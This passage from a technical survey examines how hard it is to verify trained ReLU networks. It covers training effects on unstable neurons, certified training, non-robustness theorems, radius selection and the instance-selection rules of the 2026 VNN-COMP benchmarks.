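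For example, the only solution to the equations a + a = b and ab = 1 within the permitted range is a = 1/√2, b = √2. The only weights that lead to a bad output are then irrational, so nobody can write them as fractions for a computer to check. Larger systems can have far more complicated solutions, and no general short certificate is known. The problem remains complete even when the width of the intervals is smaller than any chosen fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. For ReLU networks, proving safety for all weights in the intervals is correspondingly complete for the complementary class. According to Wurm, a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming therefore cannot handle uncertain weights with a polynomial-size encoding unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP.

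The proof requires two connections to share a single stored weight, as in convolutional networks. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when every connection has its own weight.

Unlike Soltanalian's hard instances, Wurm's also depend on exact equalities. In Soltanalian's clause networks, changing every weight and bias by up to 2⁻¹¹ moves the output by at most 23m/2048, or about 0.011m. This is less than the margin, so every network within these intervals has the same answer as the original. In Wurm's reduction, a bad output requires several equalities to hold exactly, and the proof does not cover equalities that hold only within a small tolerance. Noise therefore does not remove the NP-hardness of verification, but the additional difficulty from uncertain weights may still depend on exact equalities.

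## What gradient descent does to verification difficulty

A fast verifier for trained networks would have to use a property that training gives the weights. Gradient descent can affect verification difficulty in two ways. It changes how many neurons are unstable inside a typical box, which limits the number of cases in branch and bound. It also changes the distance from a typical input to the nearest violation, which determines whether the property being verified holds at a given radius.

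### Linear regions before and during training

Much of the evidence on unstable neurons comes from counts of a network's linear regions. Two regions meet where some neuron's input is zero, so a neuron is unstable in a box when its boundary passes through the box. A network with N neurons can have up to 2ᴺ regions, and the sawtooth network's count grows exponentially even along a single line.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, 2019) proves that networks with random starting weights have, on average, far fewer linear regions than the maximum their architecture allows. Along a line segment of fixed length, the average number of regions is proportional to the number of neurons, however the neurons are arranged in layers. A neuron's input usually changes at a moderate rate along the line, so it crosses zero only a few times, and each crossing adds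 one region.

They then trained fully connected networks for 20 passes through MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels. The number of regions along lines through the data started at about one per neuron, fell slightly, rose again and stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value. For a network with three layers of 64 neurons, a two-dimensional slice of the input space contained roughly 192², or 37,000, regions, compared with a general upper bound of 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. The theorem suggests this result for trained networks but does not imply it, because nobody has proved that the bounds it requires on gradients and biases hold after training.

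Low counts along lines and slices are weak evidence about verification, which concerns a whole box. A layer of 64 neurons on 784 inputs produces all 2⁶⁴ combinations of active and inactive neurons somewhere in the input space if its weight vectors are linearly independent, whether or not it has been trained. Inside a small box only the unstable neurons matter, but a line misses most of them. Along a line between two opposite corners chosen at random, the input of a neuron with Gaussian weights changes by only about 1/√784, or 1/28, of its range over the box, so the line crosses the boundaries of about one in 28 of the unstable neurons in the first layer.

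### Regions near the training data

Twenty passes through the data are also too few to show what happens late in training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) trained a network on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps with batches of 200, or 20,000 passes. Its measure is also closer to what a verifier must handle. It surrounds an image with pairs of opposite points at a small distance r, in several random perpendicular directions, and counts the neurons whose input is positive at some of these points and negative at others.

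This count fell, rose and then fell again after about 10,000 steps, long after the network had fitted its training data. The region boundaries moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. During the final fall, the network also began to withstand gradient-based attacks. Humayun and colleagues also saw robustness improve late in training in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, but not in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) likewise reports that complexity near the training samples keeps falling after the training loss has levelled off.

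This should make verification easier for small boxes around training pictures, but perhaps not for larger ones. The critical radius of an input is the largest perturbation size for which the network's answer provably stays the same. A box just below that radius almost touches the decision boundary, where the neurons' boundaries have accumulated. Long training could therefore make instances near the critical radius harder to verify, while making easy instances easier. This is an inference, because these experiments measured robustness with attacks and did not run a verifier.

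Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, offer a partial theory. They add Gaussian noise of size σ to every bias and calculate the expected density of region boundaries at an input x. Each neuron that can influence the output from x contributes approximately

(length of the gradient of its input) × (Gaussian density, with standard deviation σ, at the value of its input).

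With σ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, a neuron contributes 4.0 if its input is zero and 0.04 if its input is 0.3. Training can lower the density by shrinking the gradients or by moving the neurons' inputs away from zero. Patel and Montúfar prove that the average density over the data limits how much the network's output varies there. They also bound the density by the network's representation cost, which measures how large the weights must be to compute the same function, so a preference for small weights could reduce the number of nearby boundaries. The bound does not determine when the number falls, and they call the dynamics of linear regions an outstanding challenge even for shallow networks.

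### Penalties on unstable neurons

Ordinary training does not aim to make neurons stable, but it is easy to add that aim. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron's input by interval arithmetic and add the penalty

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the training loss. If the bounds are 1 and 2, the neuron is stable and the penalty is −0.995. If they are −2 and 2, the penalty is +0.995. Xiao and colleagues also pushed many weights to zero, because their verifier relies on linear programming and sparse weights leave it with fewer variables.

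They started with adversarial training, which trains the network on violations that an attack finds. The table gives their results on MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1 and each may change by up to 0.1.

| Training method | Pictures proved safe | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.0% | 2,970 s |
| With a penalty on the size of weights | 82.2% | 22.0 s |
| With small weights also removed | 89.1% | 11.7 s |
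| With some ReLUs also removed | 91.6% | 6.4 s |
| With the penalty on unstable neurons | 94.3% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers only 100 pictures, with a time limit of one hour each instead of two minutes. Its average is so close to the limit that the true mean is probably much longer. Yet accuracy on unperturbed test pictures fell only from 99.17% to 98.94% over the first four rows. The time one verifier needs can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred or more between networks that are almost equally accurate. A distribution that specifies only the architecture, data and accuracy does not determine verification time to within this factor.

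Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) say in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* that the gain depends on the radius. The penalty uses bounds for one box size, and a different size shifts the bounds. Instead of using bounds, they take gradient steps to search the box around each training picture for a point where the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave at the picture, and the loss penalises the difference. They compare the two lists of neuron inputs using cosine similarity. For example, the lists (2, −1) and (1, −0.5) have similarity 1, while (2, −1) and (1, 0.5), where the second neuron's input has changed sign, have similarity 0.6.

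Liu and colleagues report verification speedups of up to 450% on networks with 160,000 to 2.4 million parameters. They observe that adversarial training typically makes networks more robust without making them easier to verify, which agrees with the first row of the table. A robust network has no violation in the box, but a verifier needs tight enough bounds to prove that.

Certified training uses the verifier's bound as the training target. In the simplest version, interval arithmetic bounds the output over a box of inputs, and gradient descent improves that bound. The network with two hidden units from the introduction had a true maximum of 4 and an interval bound of 6, so interval arithmetic could not prove that the output stays below 4.5. Multiplying both output weights by 0.7 lowers the bound to 4.2, which proves the property. It also lowers the true maximum to 2.8. Certified training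 often loses accuracy in this way because it restricts the function more than the property requires.

These methods adapt the network to a type of verifier. The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the weights represent it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Relusplitter, which destabilises stable neurons in a verification instance without changing what the network computes. For example, if a neuron's input z lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable and outputs z. But z also equals ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2, which needs two neurons, both unstable. A verifier that detected this pattern could undo the change, so a slow verifier does not prove that the function is inherently hard to verify.

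Verifiers can also gain from stability without retraining or changing the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that a neuron that is unstable on the whole box may be stable in one of the cases that branch and bound creates. Detecting such neurons during the search reduces the remaining splits.

Training does not seem to confine instability to a fixed set of neurons. If each of ten properties makes 20 of a layer's 200 neurons unstable, these could be the same 20 neurons every time, or they could together cover all 200. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) compares standard training with five other methods on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. The training method strongly affected how much of a proof different properties could share. In most cases, however, the fraction of first-layer neurons that were stable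 for every property dropped quickly as more properties were added. A verifier therefore usually can't analyse a few unstable neurons once and reuse the result for every picture.

### Timeouts on six networks with certified training

The largest recent measurement comes from Konstantin Kaulen, who trained six convolutional networks for the 2026 competition. Four classify CIFAR-10 images, and two classify 64 × 64 pixel images from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. He trained them with MTL-IBP, which combines a loss on attacked inputs with a loss computed from interval bounds. He then ran α,β-CROWN, the competition's highest-scoring verifier, on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

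The first three percentages in each row come from Ladner and colleagues. The last is the number of timeouts divided by the total number of timeouts and proofs. It is the highest possible failure rate among safe instances, which would occur if every instance that timed out were safe. The calculation assumes that the proofs and timeouts come from the same run and concern correctly classified pictures.

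| Data and radius | Network | Classified correctly | Proved safe | Timed out | Highest possible failure rate on safe instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 3.7% |
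| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 7.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 12.4% |
| All six | | 61.16% | 42.10% | 4.99% | 10.6% |

Overall, 2,994 of the 60,000 instances (4.99%) timed out. This rate is low partly because misclassified images are already violations, so the verifier needs little computation to resolve them. The timeout rate on safe instances could be about twice as high.

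At radius 2/255, the wider network timed out more than twice as often. The choice of pictures cannot explain this difference, because 10,000 pictures determine each rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. Subtracting proofs and timeouts from the correctly classified pictures leaves 10.9% with a violation for the standard network and 10.8% for the wider one. Pictures that timed out may or may not be safe, so the safe share is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The wider network could therefore be the more robust of the two, even though it has fewer certified pictures.

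At 8/255, width made no measurable difference and timeouts were much rarer. Kaulen trained separate networks for each radius rather than verifying the 2/255 networks at 8/255, so these results don't show that larger boxes are easier to verify. A network trained for 8/255 has to satisfy a much stricter requirement, and its accuracy is 26 to 28 percentage points lower. Its training probably relied more on interval bounds, which would leave fewer unstable neurons.

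The results cannot show how difficulty grows with size. With only two widths, a failure rate proportional to the width could fit the data as well as an exponential one. Each row also describes a single training run, so part of the difference between widths could come from the random seed or the training settings. Finally, average polynomial time depends on the tail of the running-time distribution, which a single time limit does not measure.

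### Training that ends near violations

Ordinary gradient training, without certified bounds or penalties, can settle many instances in the opposite way, by leaving violations close to typical inputs. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and any width. They consider gradient flow with the logistic or exponential loss, two standard losses for classification with labels yᵢ = ±1. The m training inputs xᵢ have length √d, and the theorem requires

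m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(M + 1)),

where M is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. Each class must also contain at least a fixed share c of the examples.

Under these conditions, a single vector of length O(√(d/m)/c) changes the network's answer on every training example when it is subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. The result holds for any starting weights from which gradient flow drives the loss to zero.

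The proof uses a known result about the direction in which the weights grow. Once the network N classifies every example correctly, gradient flow keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction converges to a stationary point of the problem "minimise the sum of squared weights subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for all i". At such a point, the weight vector of hidden unit j is

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where vⱼ is the unit's output weight, the λᵢ are nonnegative, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the unit is active on example i and 0 if it is inactive.

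For exactly perpendicular inputs, this formula shows why one direction works for all examples. Let u be the sum of all yₖxₖ. Then wⱼ · u = vⱼ d Σ λᵢsᵢⱼ, which is either zero or has the same sign as vⱼ. Moving an input against u therefore never raises the preactivation of a unit with a positive output weight or lowers that of a unit with a negative one, so no unit counteracts the fall in the output.

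Vardi and colleagues construct a robust network for the same data by giving each example its own hidden unit, which is inactive on all other examples. With 3,072-dimensional inputs and perpendicular examples, changing this network's answer takes a perturbation of length almost 13.9, a quarter of the input's length. If there are 1,024 such examples, the most the theorem allows, and half are in each class, gradient flow converges to a network whose answer can be changed by a perturbation of length about 3.5 times an unspecified constant.

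CIFAR-10 does not meet these conditions. It has tens of thousands of training images, and they are far from perpendicular because pixel values are never negative. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version for larger datasets in which only a limited number of examples lie exactly at the margin. In their experiments, the same perturbation changed almost all predicted labels even when the dataset was much larger than the input dimension.

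The result concerns training examples, but something similar can happen on new data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that when data form clusters with nearly uncorrelated centres, gradient flow finds networks with one hidden layer that generalise well but have violations near the data, even though robust networks exist. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) proves that gradient flow on clustered data gives robust networks if a polynomial version of ReLU replaces the usual one. The tendency towards nearby violations therefore depends on the combination of data and architecture.

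A different proof covers lazy training, in which a network's weights barely move. This is one of the few settings in which theorists can prove that gradient descent succeeds. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) start from Gaussian weights, as Bubeck and colleagues did for untrained networks, and let each hidden unit's weight vector move by at most C/√m, where m is now the width. With 3,072 inputs, the starting vector has length about 55. At width 10,000 with C = 1, it can move by at most 0.01, or about 0.02% of its length.

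Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed input of length 1 and dimension d, with high probability moving the input by one gradient step of length about 1/√d changes the answer of every network within this distance of the starting weights. This holds for any training algorithm that keeps the weights this close, including adversarial training. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, the error under such perturbations is at least 90% with high probability. The proof requires a width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24). If all constants are 1, no such width exists until d reaches about three million. Their experiments nevertheless support the result at realistic sizes, and robustness improved when the weights could move further.

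These theorems show that many instances are easy. When the radius exceeds the guaranteed distance, the instance is unsafe, and one gradient step or a vector computed from the training data produces a violation. A verifier that tries this first solves these instances in the time of a few network evaluations. But the theorems do not bound the number of unstable neurons at a smaller radius, where the network may be safe, or the time needed to certify an instance there. A pipeline could produce networks that are trivial to refute at radius 3 but extremely hard to certify at radius 0.3.

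### Sixteen training runs per architecture

Most of these measurements use one trained network per setting, whereas the definition of a distributional problem requires many random draws. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) came closer to this by training 16 networks on MNIST for each of three architectures and each radius, from different random starting weights and without adversarial training. Two architectures have six hidden layers, of 100 or 200 neurons each, and the third is a small convolutional network. Average test accuracies ranged from 97.0% to 98.6%.

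They then counted how many pictures each incomplete verifier could certify, and calculated the mean and standard deviation over the 16 networks. Their two new methods performed well across architectures and radii, so their advantage did not depend on one random seed. The counts do not measure how long a complete verifier would need on the remaining pictures.

Many pictures can remain with neither a proof nor a known violation. In a separate comparison, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues ran six methods on the first 1,000 test pictures, using a radius of 0.026 and a small published network with six layers of 100 neurons and ordinary training. The quickest method certified 160 pictures and the best certified 441. Gradient-based attacks failed on 842, so even the best method left 401 pictures undecided.

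Sixteen runs give a useful estimate of typical variation but can easily miss rare seeds. If one seed in 20 produced a network that was exceptionally hard to verify, the chance of 16 runs including no such seed would be 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Testing more pictures on the same networks doesn't help, because 1,000 pictures on each of 16 networks still sample the training randomness only 16 times.

### What would count as evidence of hardness

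Experiments with more seeds and longer time limits would show how existing verifiers scale, but another algorithm might still solve the instances on which they fail. If NP has problems that are hard on average, contrived training pipelines can produce hard instances, because they can start from a formula or use gradient steps to imitate another program. There is no comparable evidence for a pipeline that someone would use to train a classifier.

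The planted-instance argument suggests looking for a modified pipeline whose networks always have a violation in the box but which no efficient test can tell apart from the ordinary pipeline's networks. The modification might be a special choice of starting weights or a few altered training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors come closest, but they apply to training on random features, which leaves most of the network untrained. One would also have to show that most ordinary networks are safe at the same radius. Otherwise an attack might settle the typical instance in one step, as it does under lazy training.

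Researchers can test a candidate planting before anyone has proved hardness. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark with deliberately hidden violations that standard attacks struggle to find. If an efficient program could reliably tell such networks from ordinary ones by their weights, the planting would provide no evidence of hardness. If many different detection methods failed as the networks grew, the evidence would resemble that for planted cuts in random graphs, where hardness is a conjecture supported by the repeated failure of algorithms.

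A less ambitious goal is a lower bound for one family of verifiers. For example, one might prove that for most networks from some pipeline, branch and bound with a given type of linear bound needs exponentially many cases to certify a safe box. The result could be unconditional, like the resolution lower bounds for random 3-SAT. The theorem would have to specify how the verifier may rewrite the network first, since one stable neuron can sometimes replace two unstable ones. The proof would also need a sufficiently precise description of the trained weights, which currently exists mainly for lazy training and for the end point of gradient flow on nearly perpendicular data.

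## Which properties are tested, and what benchmarks measure

A training pipeline supplies the network but not the property to verify. For image classifiers, the radius of the box around an image can by itself determine whether a verifier finishes in a fraction of a second or times out. Published success rates therefore depend on how researchers chose the properties as well as on the networks, and benchmark makers often choose properties because they are difficult.

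### The critical radius

For a given network and picture, a larger box contains every point of a smaller one, so enlarging the box can only add violations. The instance is safe up to the critical radius and unsafe beyond it.

Suppose the network with two hidden units from the introduction is tested on a box of radius r ≤ 1 around (0, 0), with the condition y ≤ 3. The maximum output on the box is 2 + 2r, so the critical radius is 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives the bound 2 + 4r, which proves the property up to r = 0.25. The straight-line bound, 2 + 3r, proves it up to r = 1/3. A verifier has to split into cases only when r is between 1/3 and 0.5.

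The instance is unsafe when r exceeds 0.5, and violations become easier to find as the box grows. About 1% of the points in the box violate the condition at r = 0.51, and about 28% do at r = 1. Bounds therefore have almost no slack near the critical radius, and an attack has a very small target. A loose bound is enough to prove safety far below that radius, and the first attack usually succeeds far above it.

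In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured critical radii for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. For each network, they used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding any it misclassified, and searched a grid of 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399, with a one-hour limit per query. They located the critical radius to within one grid step in 97.4% of cases. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the critical radii of the test images follow a log-normal distribution.

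The test is not very sensitive. With about 96 pictures per network, its standard version rejects the hypothesis only if the observed and predicted shares differ by about 14 percentage points at some radius, and it is even less likely to reject if the curve was fitted to the same pictures. The pattern also depends on training and architecture. On test pictures, the hypothesis failed for all four adversarially trained versions of two of these networks and for five of six convolutional MNIST networks.

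Adversarial training also made the critical radius harder to locate. For one of the two networks, 5% of test pictures had a failed query between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest with a known violation when the network was trained without it. That share rose to 31% with one form of adversarial training and to 35% with another. Bosman and colleagues attribute these failures to the complexity of queries near the boundary between safe and unsafe radii. However, the failures cluster there partly because binary search, the method they used, makes most of its queries near that boundary.

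### One network at five radii

If critical radii are log-normal, the effect of the choice of radius on a verifier's record is easy to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that the natural logarithm of the critical radius has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a verifier times out exactly when the tested radius is within about 10% of the critical one.

| Radius tested, relative to the median critical radius | Safe instances | Timeouts among all instances | Timeouts among safe instances |
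|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 99.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| ½ | 91.7% | 6% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 6% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 47% |

Every row uses the same network, pictures and verifier, yet the overall timeout rate varies by a factor of more than 40. At four times the median, the verifier settles 99.6% of the instances but fails on almost half of the safe ones. The outer rows depend on the tails of the distribution, and 96 pictures provide very little information about those tails.

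The radius can also reverse a comparison between networks. On the training pictures in the MNIST study, one network was robust at radius 0.012 on every picture it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At radius 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. The choice of pictures matters too, though less predictably. A test picture with a large critical radius on one network tended to have a large one on another, but the average rank correlation was only 0.39, so how easy or hard a picture is depends partly on the network.

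Other properties have parameters with similar effects. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) considers whether a network always gives slightly different inputs the same answer when its confidence exceeds a threshold. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with the perturbation fixed at 0.001, verification took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and timed out at 0.6. Lowering the threshold enlarges the region on which the verifier must prove the property.

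*FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness when an adversary may change a limited number of pixels. It settled 99.8% of candidate instances with three pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five. A picture with 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. The experiments with four or more pixels left out the largest network and the one for CIFAR-10, because verifying these networks was already slow with three pixels. Including them would probably have made the success rate fall faster.

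The order in which a verifier receives properties can also matter. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, reused the search tree from one instance to start the search on a related one, such as the same picture with a different radius. This reduced running times in most cases and settled some instances that the solver could not finish from scratch. Average-case definitions assume that the verifier handles each instance separately, so they do not account for these savings.

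### Restricting the property to likely inputs

A box around a test picture contains mostly images that no camera would produce, and a property over the whole input space covers even more of them. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) restricts the property to inputs that are likely under a distribution learned by a flow model, an invertible network that turns simple random noise into pictures. The flow model's layers change all volumes by the same factor, so the most likely pictures correspond to a ball around the origin in noise space. With a suitable choice of noise, linear constraints describe this ball exactly. The verifier then treats the flow model followed by the classifier as one network, with the ball as its set of allowed inputs.

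One experiment tested whether a classifier of 10-by-10-pixel digits is confident whenever it labels an image as a 7, and likewise for 8. The violations looked like noise without the flow model, but like handwritten digits when the flow model was used to allow only the most typical 1% of images.

A proof covers only the chosen percentage of the pictures that the flow model generates, so a proof over the most typical 1% leaves the other 99% unverified. If the noise consists of 100 independent standard Laplace variables, the ball for 1% has a radius of about 78, measured by the sum of absolute values, and the ball for 99% has a radius of about 125. A proof over the larger ball would imply that a random picture from the model is a violation with probability at most 1%, but it would be harder to obtain. In one experiment that enlarged the set of allowed inputs, the verifier Marabou reached its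 200-second limit at a size for which another tool, ERAN, found a proof within 20 milliseconds.

This approach defines a property without choosing individual pictures. It also makes the flow model part of the property sampler, so an average-case claim would have to specify how to train two networks. The guarantee applies to the flow model's distribution, which may differ from that of real pictures.

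### How the 2026 competition chose its instances

Most evidence about practical difficulty comes from benchmarks. The main track of the 2026 verification competition had 24 of them, with 3,373 instances. Tool developers and other researchers proposed the benchmarks, and a benchmark entered the main track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it. Teams have a reason to favour benchmarks that their own tools can handle. The developers of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24.

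Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions, which contain very different rules for selecting instances.

| Benchmark | Instances | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 200 | Drops pictures on which a strong attack succeeds or a fast linear bound gives a proof |
| CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet | 400 | Drops pictures that a fast linear bound certifies |
| Power-grid control (ml4acopf) | 69 | Adjusts the perturbation and threshold until a simple gradient attack fails |
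| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | Balances instances by past running time |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | Encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas |
| Relusplitter | 120 | Rewrites networks from older benchmarks to add unstable neurons |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | Generates random networks with two inputs and random output thresholds |

These rules make sense for a competition, which has to rank tools, because an instance that every tool solves in a second does not help distinguish them. The attack used to filter the vision-transformer set had 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, so few of the remaining instances have violations that are easy to find.

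The time limits are also design choices. The rules allow each benchmark about six hours in total, so a proposer who submits more instances must usually give each one less time. The aircraft networks have 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, although their original verification times ranged from seconds to days.

SAT ReLU is the closest of these benchmarks to the distributions that complexity theorists study. Its formulas have v variables, with v between 2 and 100, and between v and 5v clauses. Its networks have as many hidden units as those in Sälzer and Lange's reduction, but use a second output to exclude inputs other than 0 and 1. Half of the formulas are unsatisfiable, because the benchmark's maker needed equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, with known answers, to test verifiers for errors. Simply sampling formulas at random would not give this balance.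 Large random 3-SAT formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable, so if the number of clauses per variable were uniform between 1 and 5, only about 18% of large formulas would be unsatisfiable.

TLL Verify Bench comes closer to a distributional problem with a size parameter. It has networks of eight sizes, with 30 random examples of each, and the time limit determines how many enter the competition. Each instance also has a random output threshold and direction. The proposer notes that specialised algorithms verify this type of network quickly, so slow results from general-purpose tools would not be evidence that the distribution is hard.

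### How filtering changes a failure rate

In an example with invented numbers, someone draws 1,000 pictures for one network. A gradient-based attack finds violations for 500, and a fast bound certifies another 400. The benchmark keeps the remaining 100. A complete verifier then proves 60 of these safe, finds violations in 10 and times out on 30.

The published timeout rate is 30%, but on the original 1,000 pictures a verifier that starts with the same attack and bound times out on only 3%. Among safe instances, the rate is at most 30/(400 + 60 + 30), or about 6%, if all 30 timeouts are safe. All three figures are correct, but each describes a different set of instances. Calculating the 3% from the benchmark requires knowing that the filter kept one picture in ten.

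A similar difference occurs in the benchmark Challenging Certified Training, which Konstantin Kaulen built from his 60,000 runs on six networks with certified training. For each network, he drew two instances that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Past timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 4.99% of the original runs.

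Filtering by a particular method also affects comparisons between tools. A filter that uses a fast bound removes the instances the bound certifies, including any that are hard for another type of verifier, so the benchmark doesn't show the bound's advantage on them. The remaining instances are those on which the bound fails, and the other verifier may solve some of them easily.

### What the count of 3,164 describes

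α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. It reported 1,182 unsafe and 1,982 safe. This percentage describes a list of instances that proposers selected and participants voted for, on specified hardware and with limits that the proposers set. It does not estimate the success rate on deployed networks, or even on the test pictures from which the filtered benchmarks came.

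The safeNLP benchmark, which checks sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units, has 1,080 of the 3,164 instances. Another benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems, has 12. The official ranking gives every benchmark equal weight, so each of those 12 instances counts as much as 90 from safeNLP. Weighting every instance equally gives a different distribution, and a verifier could improve on one distribution while getting worse on the other.

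SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of how many instances need a search. It runs a gradient-based attack, then tries two linear bounds, and never splits into cases. It settled 1,551 instances, or 46% of the main track. It gave 1,007 unsafe answers, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 safe answers, 27% as many. Most of the additional answers from α,β-CROWN were therefore certifications, even though the list was chosen partly to defeat attacks. The comparison is rough, because SuperSimple has results for only 17 of the benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues count 14 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid violation.

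Wrong answers are a problem for any average-case estimate because an errorless heuristic must never answer incorrectly. The competition accepts a claimed violation only if running the network confirms it. A false "safe" answer is harder to detect because another tool has to find a violation.

### Instances with known answers

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building instances whose answers are known in advance. Its framework, VeriStress-GT, was released in May 2026 and has nine types of construction. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 safe instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each.

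One construction uses pairs of neurons that cannot both be inactive. For a picture x₀, a weight vector w and a small positive number γ, the two neurons receive

z₁ = γ + w · (x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w · (x − x₀).

The two inputs in each pair always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The correct label's score is the smallest of these larger values over all pairs, and every other score is zero, so the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the box. Yet if γ = 0.1 and w · (x − x₀) ranges from −1 to 1 over the box, each neuron's input lies between −0.9 and 1.1, so both neurons are unstable. A bound that treats them separately allows both to be zero at once and cannot prove the property. With 128 pairs there are 256 unstable neurons, but adding the two inputs in each pair still proves the property.

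Other constructions show that size alone does not make an instance hard. In one, the first layers map the whole box to a single point, and a network of up to 50 layers processes that point. Four of the five verifiers solved all five instances of this type, in about six seconds or less on average. The fifth verifier could not read the networks.

A third construction again uses the critical radius. Troxell and colleagues calculate it exactly for small networks by mixed-integer linear programming, then set the box's radius to a fraction of it, from 0.5 to just under 1. At 0.999 of the critical value, several verifiers wrongly reported violations, mainly because of numerical tolerances. Using radii slightly above the critical value, Troxell and colleagues also found a bug that made one popular verifier certify unsafe instances. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

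The table gives the number of correct results for three of these families and for oval21, an older benchmark of convolutional networks.

| Family | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of opposed neurons | 13 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 (unsupported) |
| Fraction of the critical radius | 19 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 27 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
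| Polynomial networks | 16 of 22 | 0 of 22 (unsupported) | 11 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 22 (unsupported) |
| oval21 | 15 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The most extreme contrast is between PyRAT, which solved 14 of 14, and nnenum, which solved none because it does not support the operations in those networks. That contrast therefore does not measure difficulty, but Marabou's 2 of 14 is a real difference in performance. On polynomial networks, whose units raise their input to a power instead of applying a ReLU, α,β-CROWN solved 16 of 22 while PyRAT timed out on all of them. The answers for polynomial networks are less certain than for the other families because they rest on a numerical search for violations from 50 random starting points. All runs used CPUs, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it is designed for GPUs.

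### The difficulty profile

To explain such differences, Troxell and colleagues describe each instance by a difficulty profile, five numbers that they calculate without a verifier. The margin at an input is the amount by which the output condition holds there.

- Minimum margin: the smallest margin among sampled points in the box.
- Interval gap: the minimum margin minus the lower bound from interval arithmetic, divided by the size of the minimum margin.
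- Unstable fraction: the share of neurons that are unstable according to interval arithmetic.
- Local complexity: the logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients of the margin among the samples.
- Effective dimension: the average of (sum of absolute gradient entries)² ÷ (sum of squared gradient entries). This is 1 if only one input affects the margin, and m if m inputs affect it equally.

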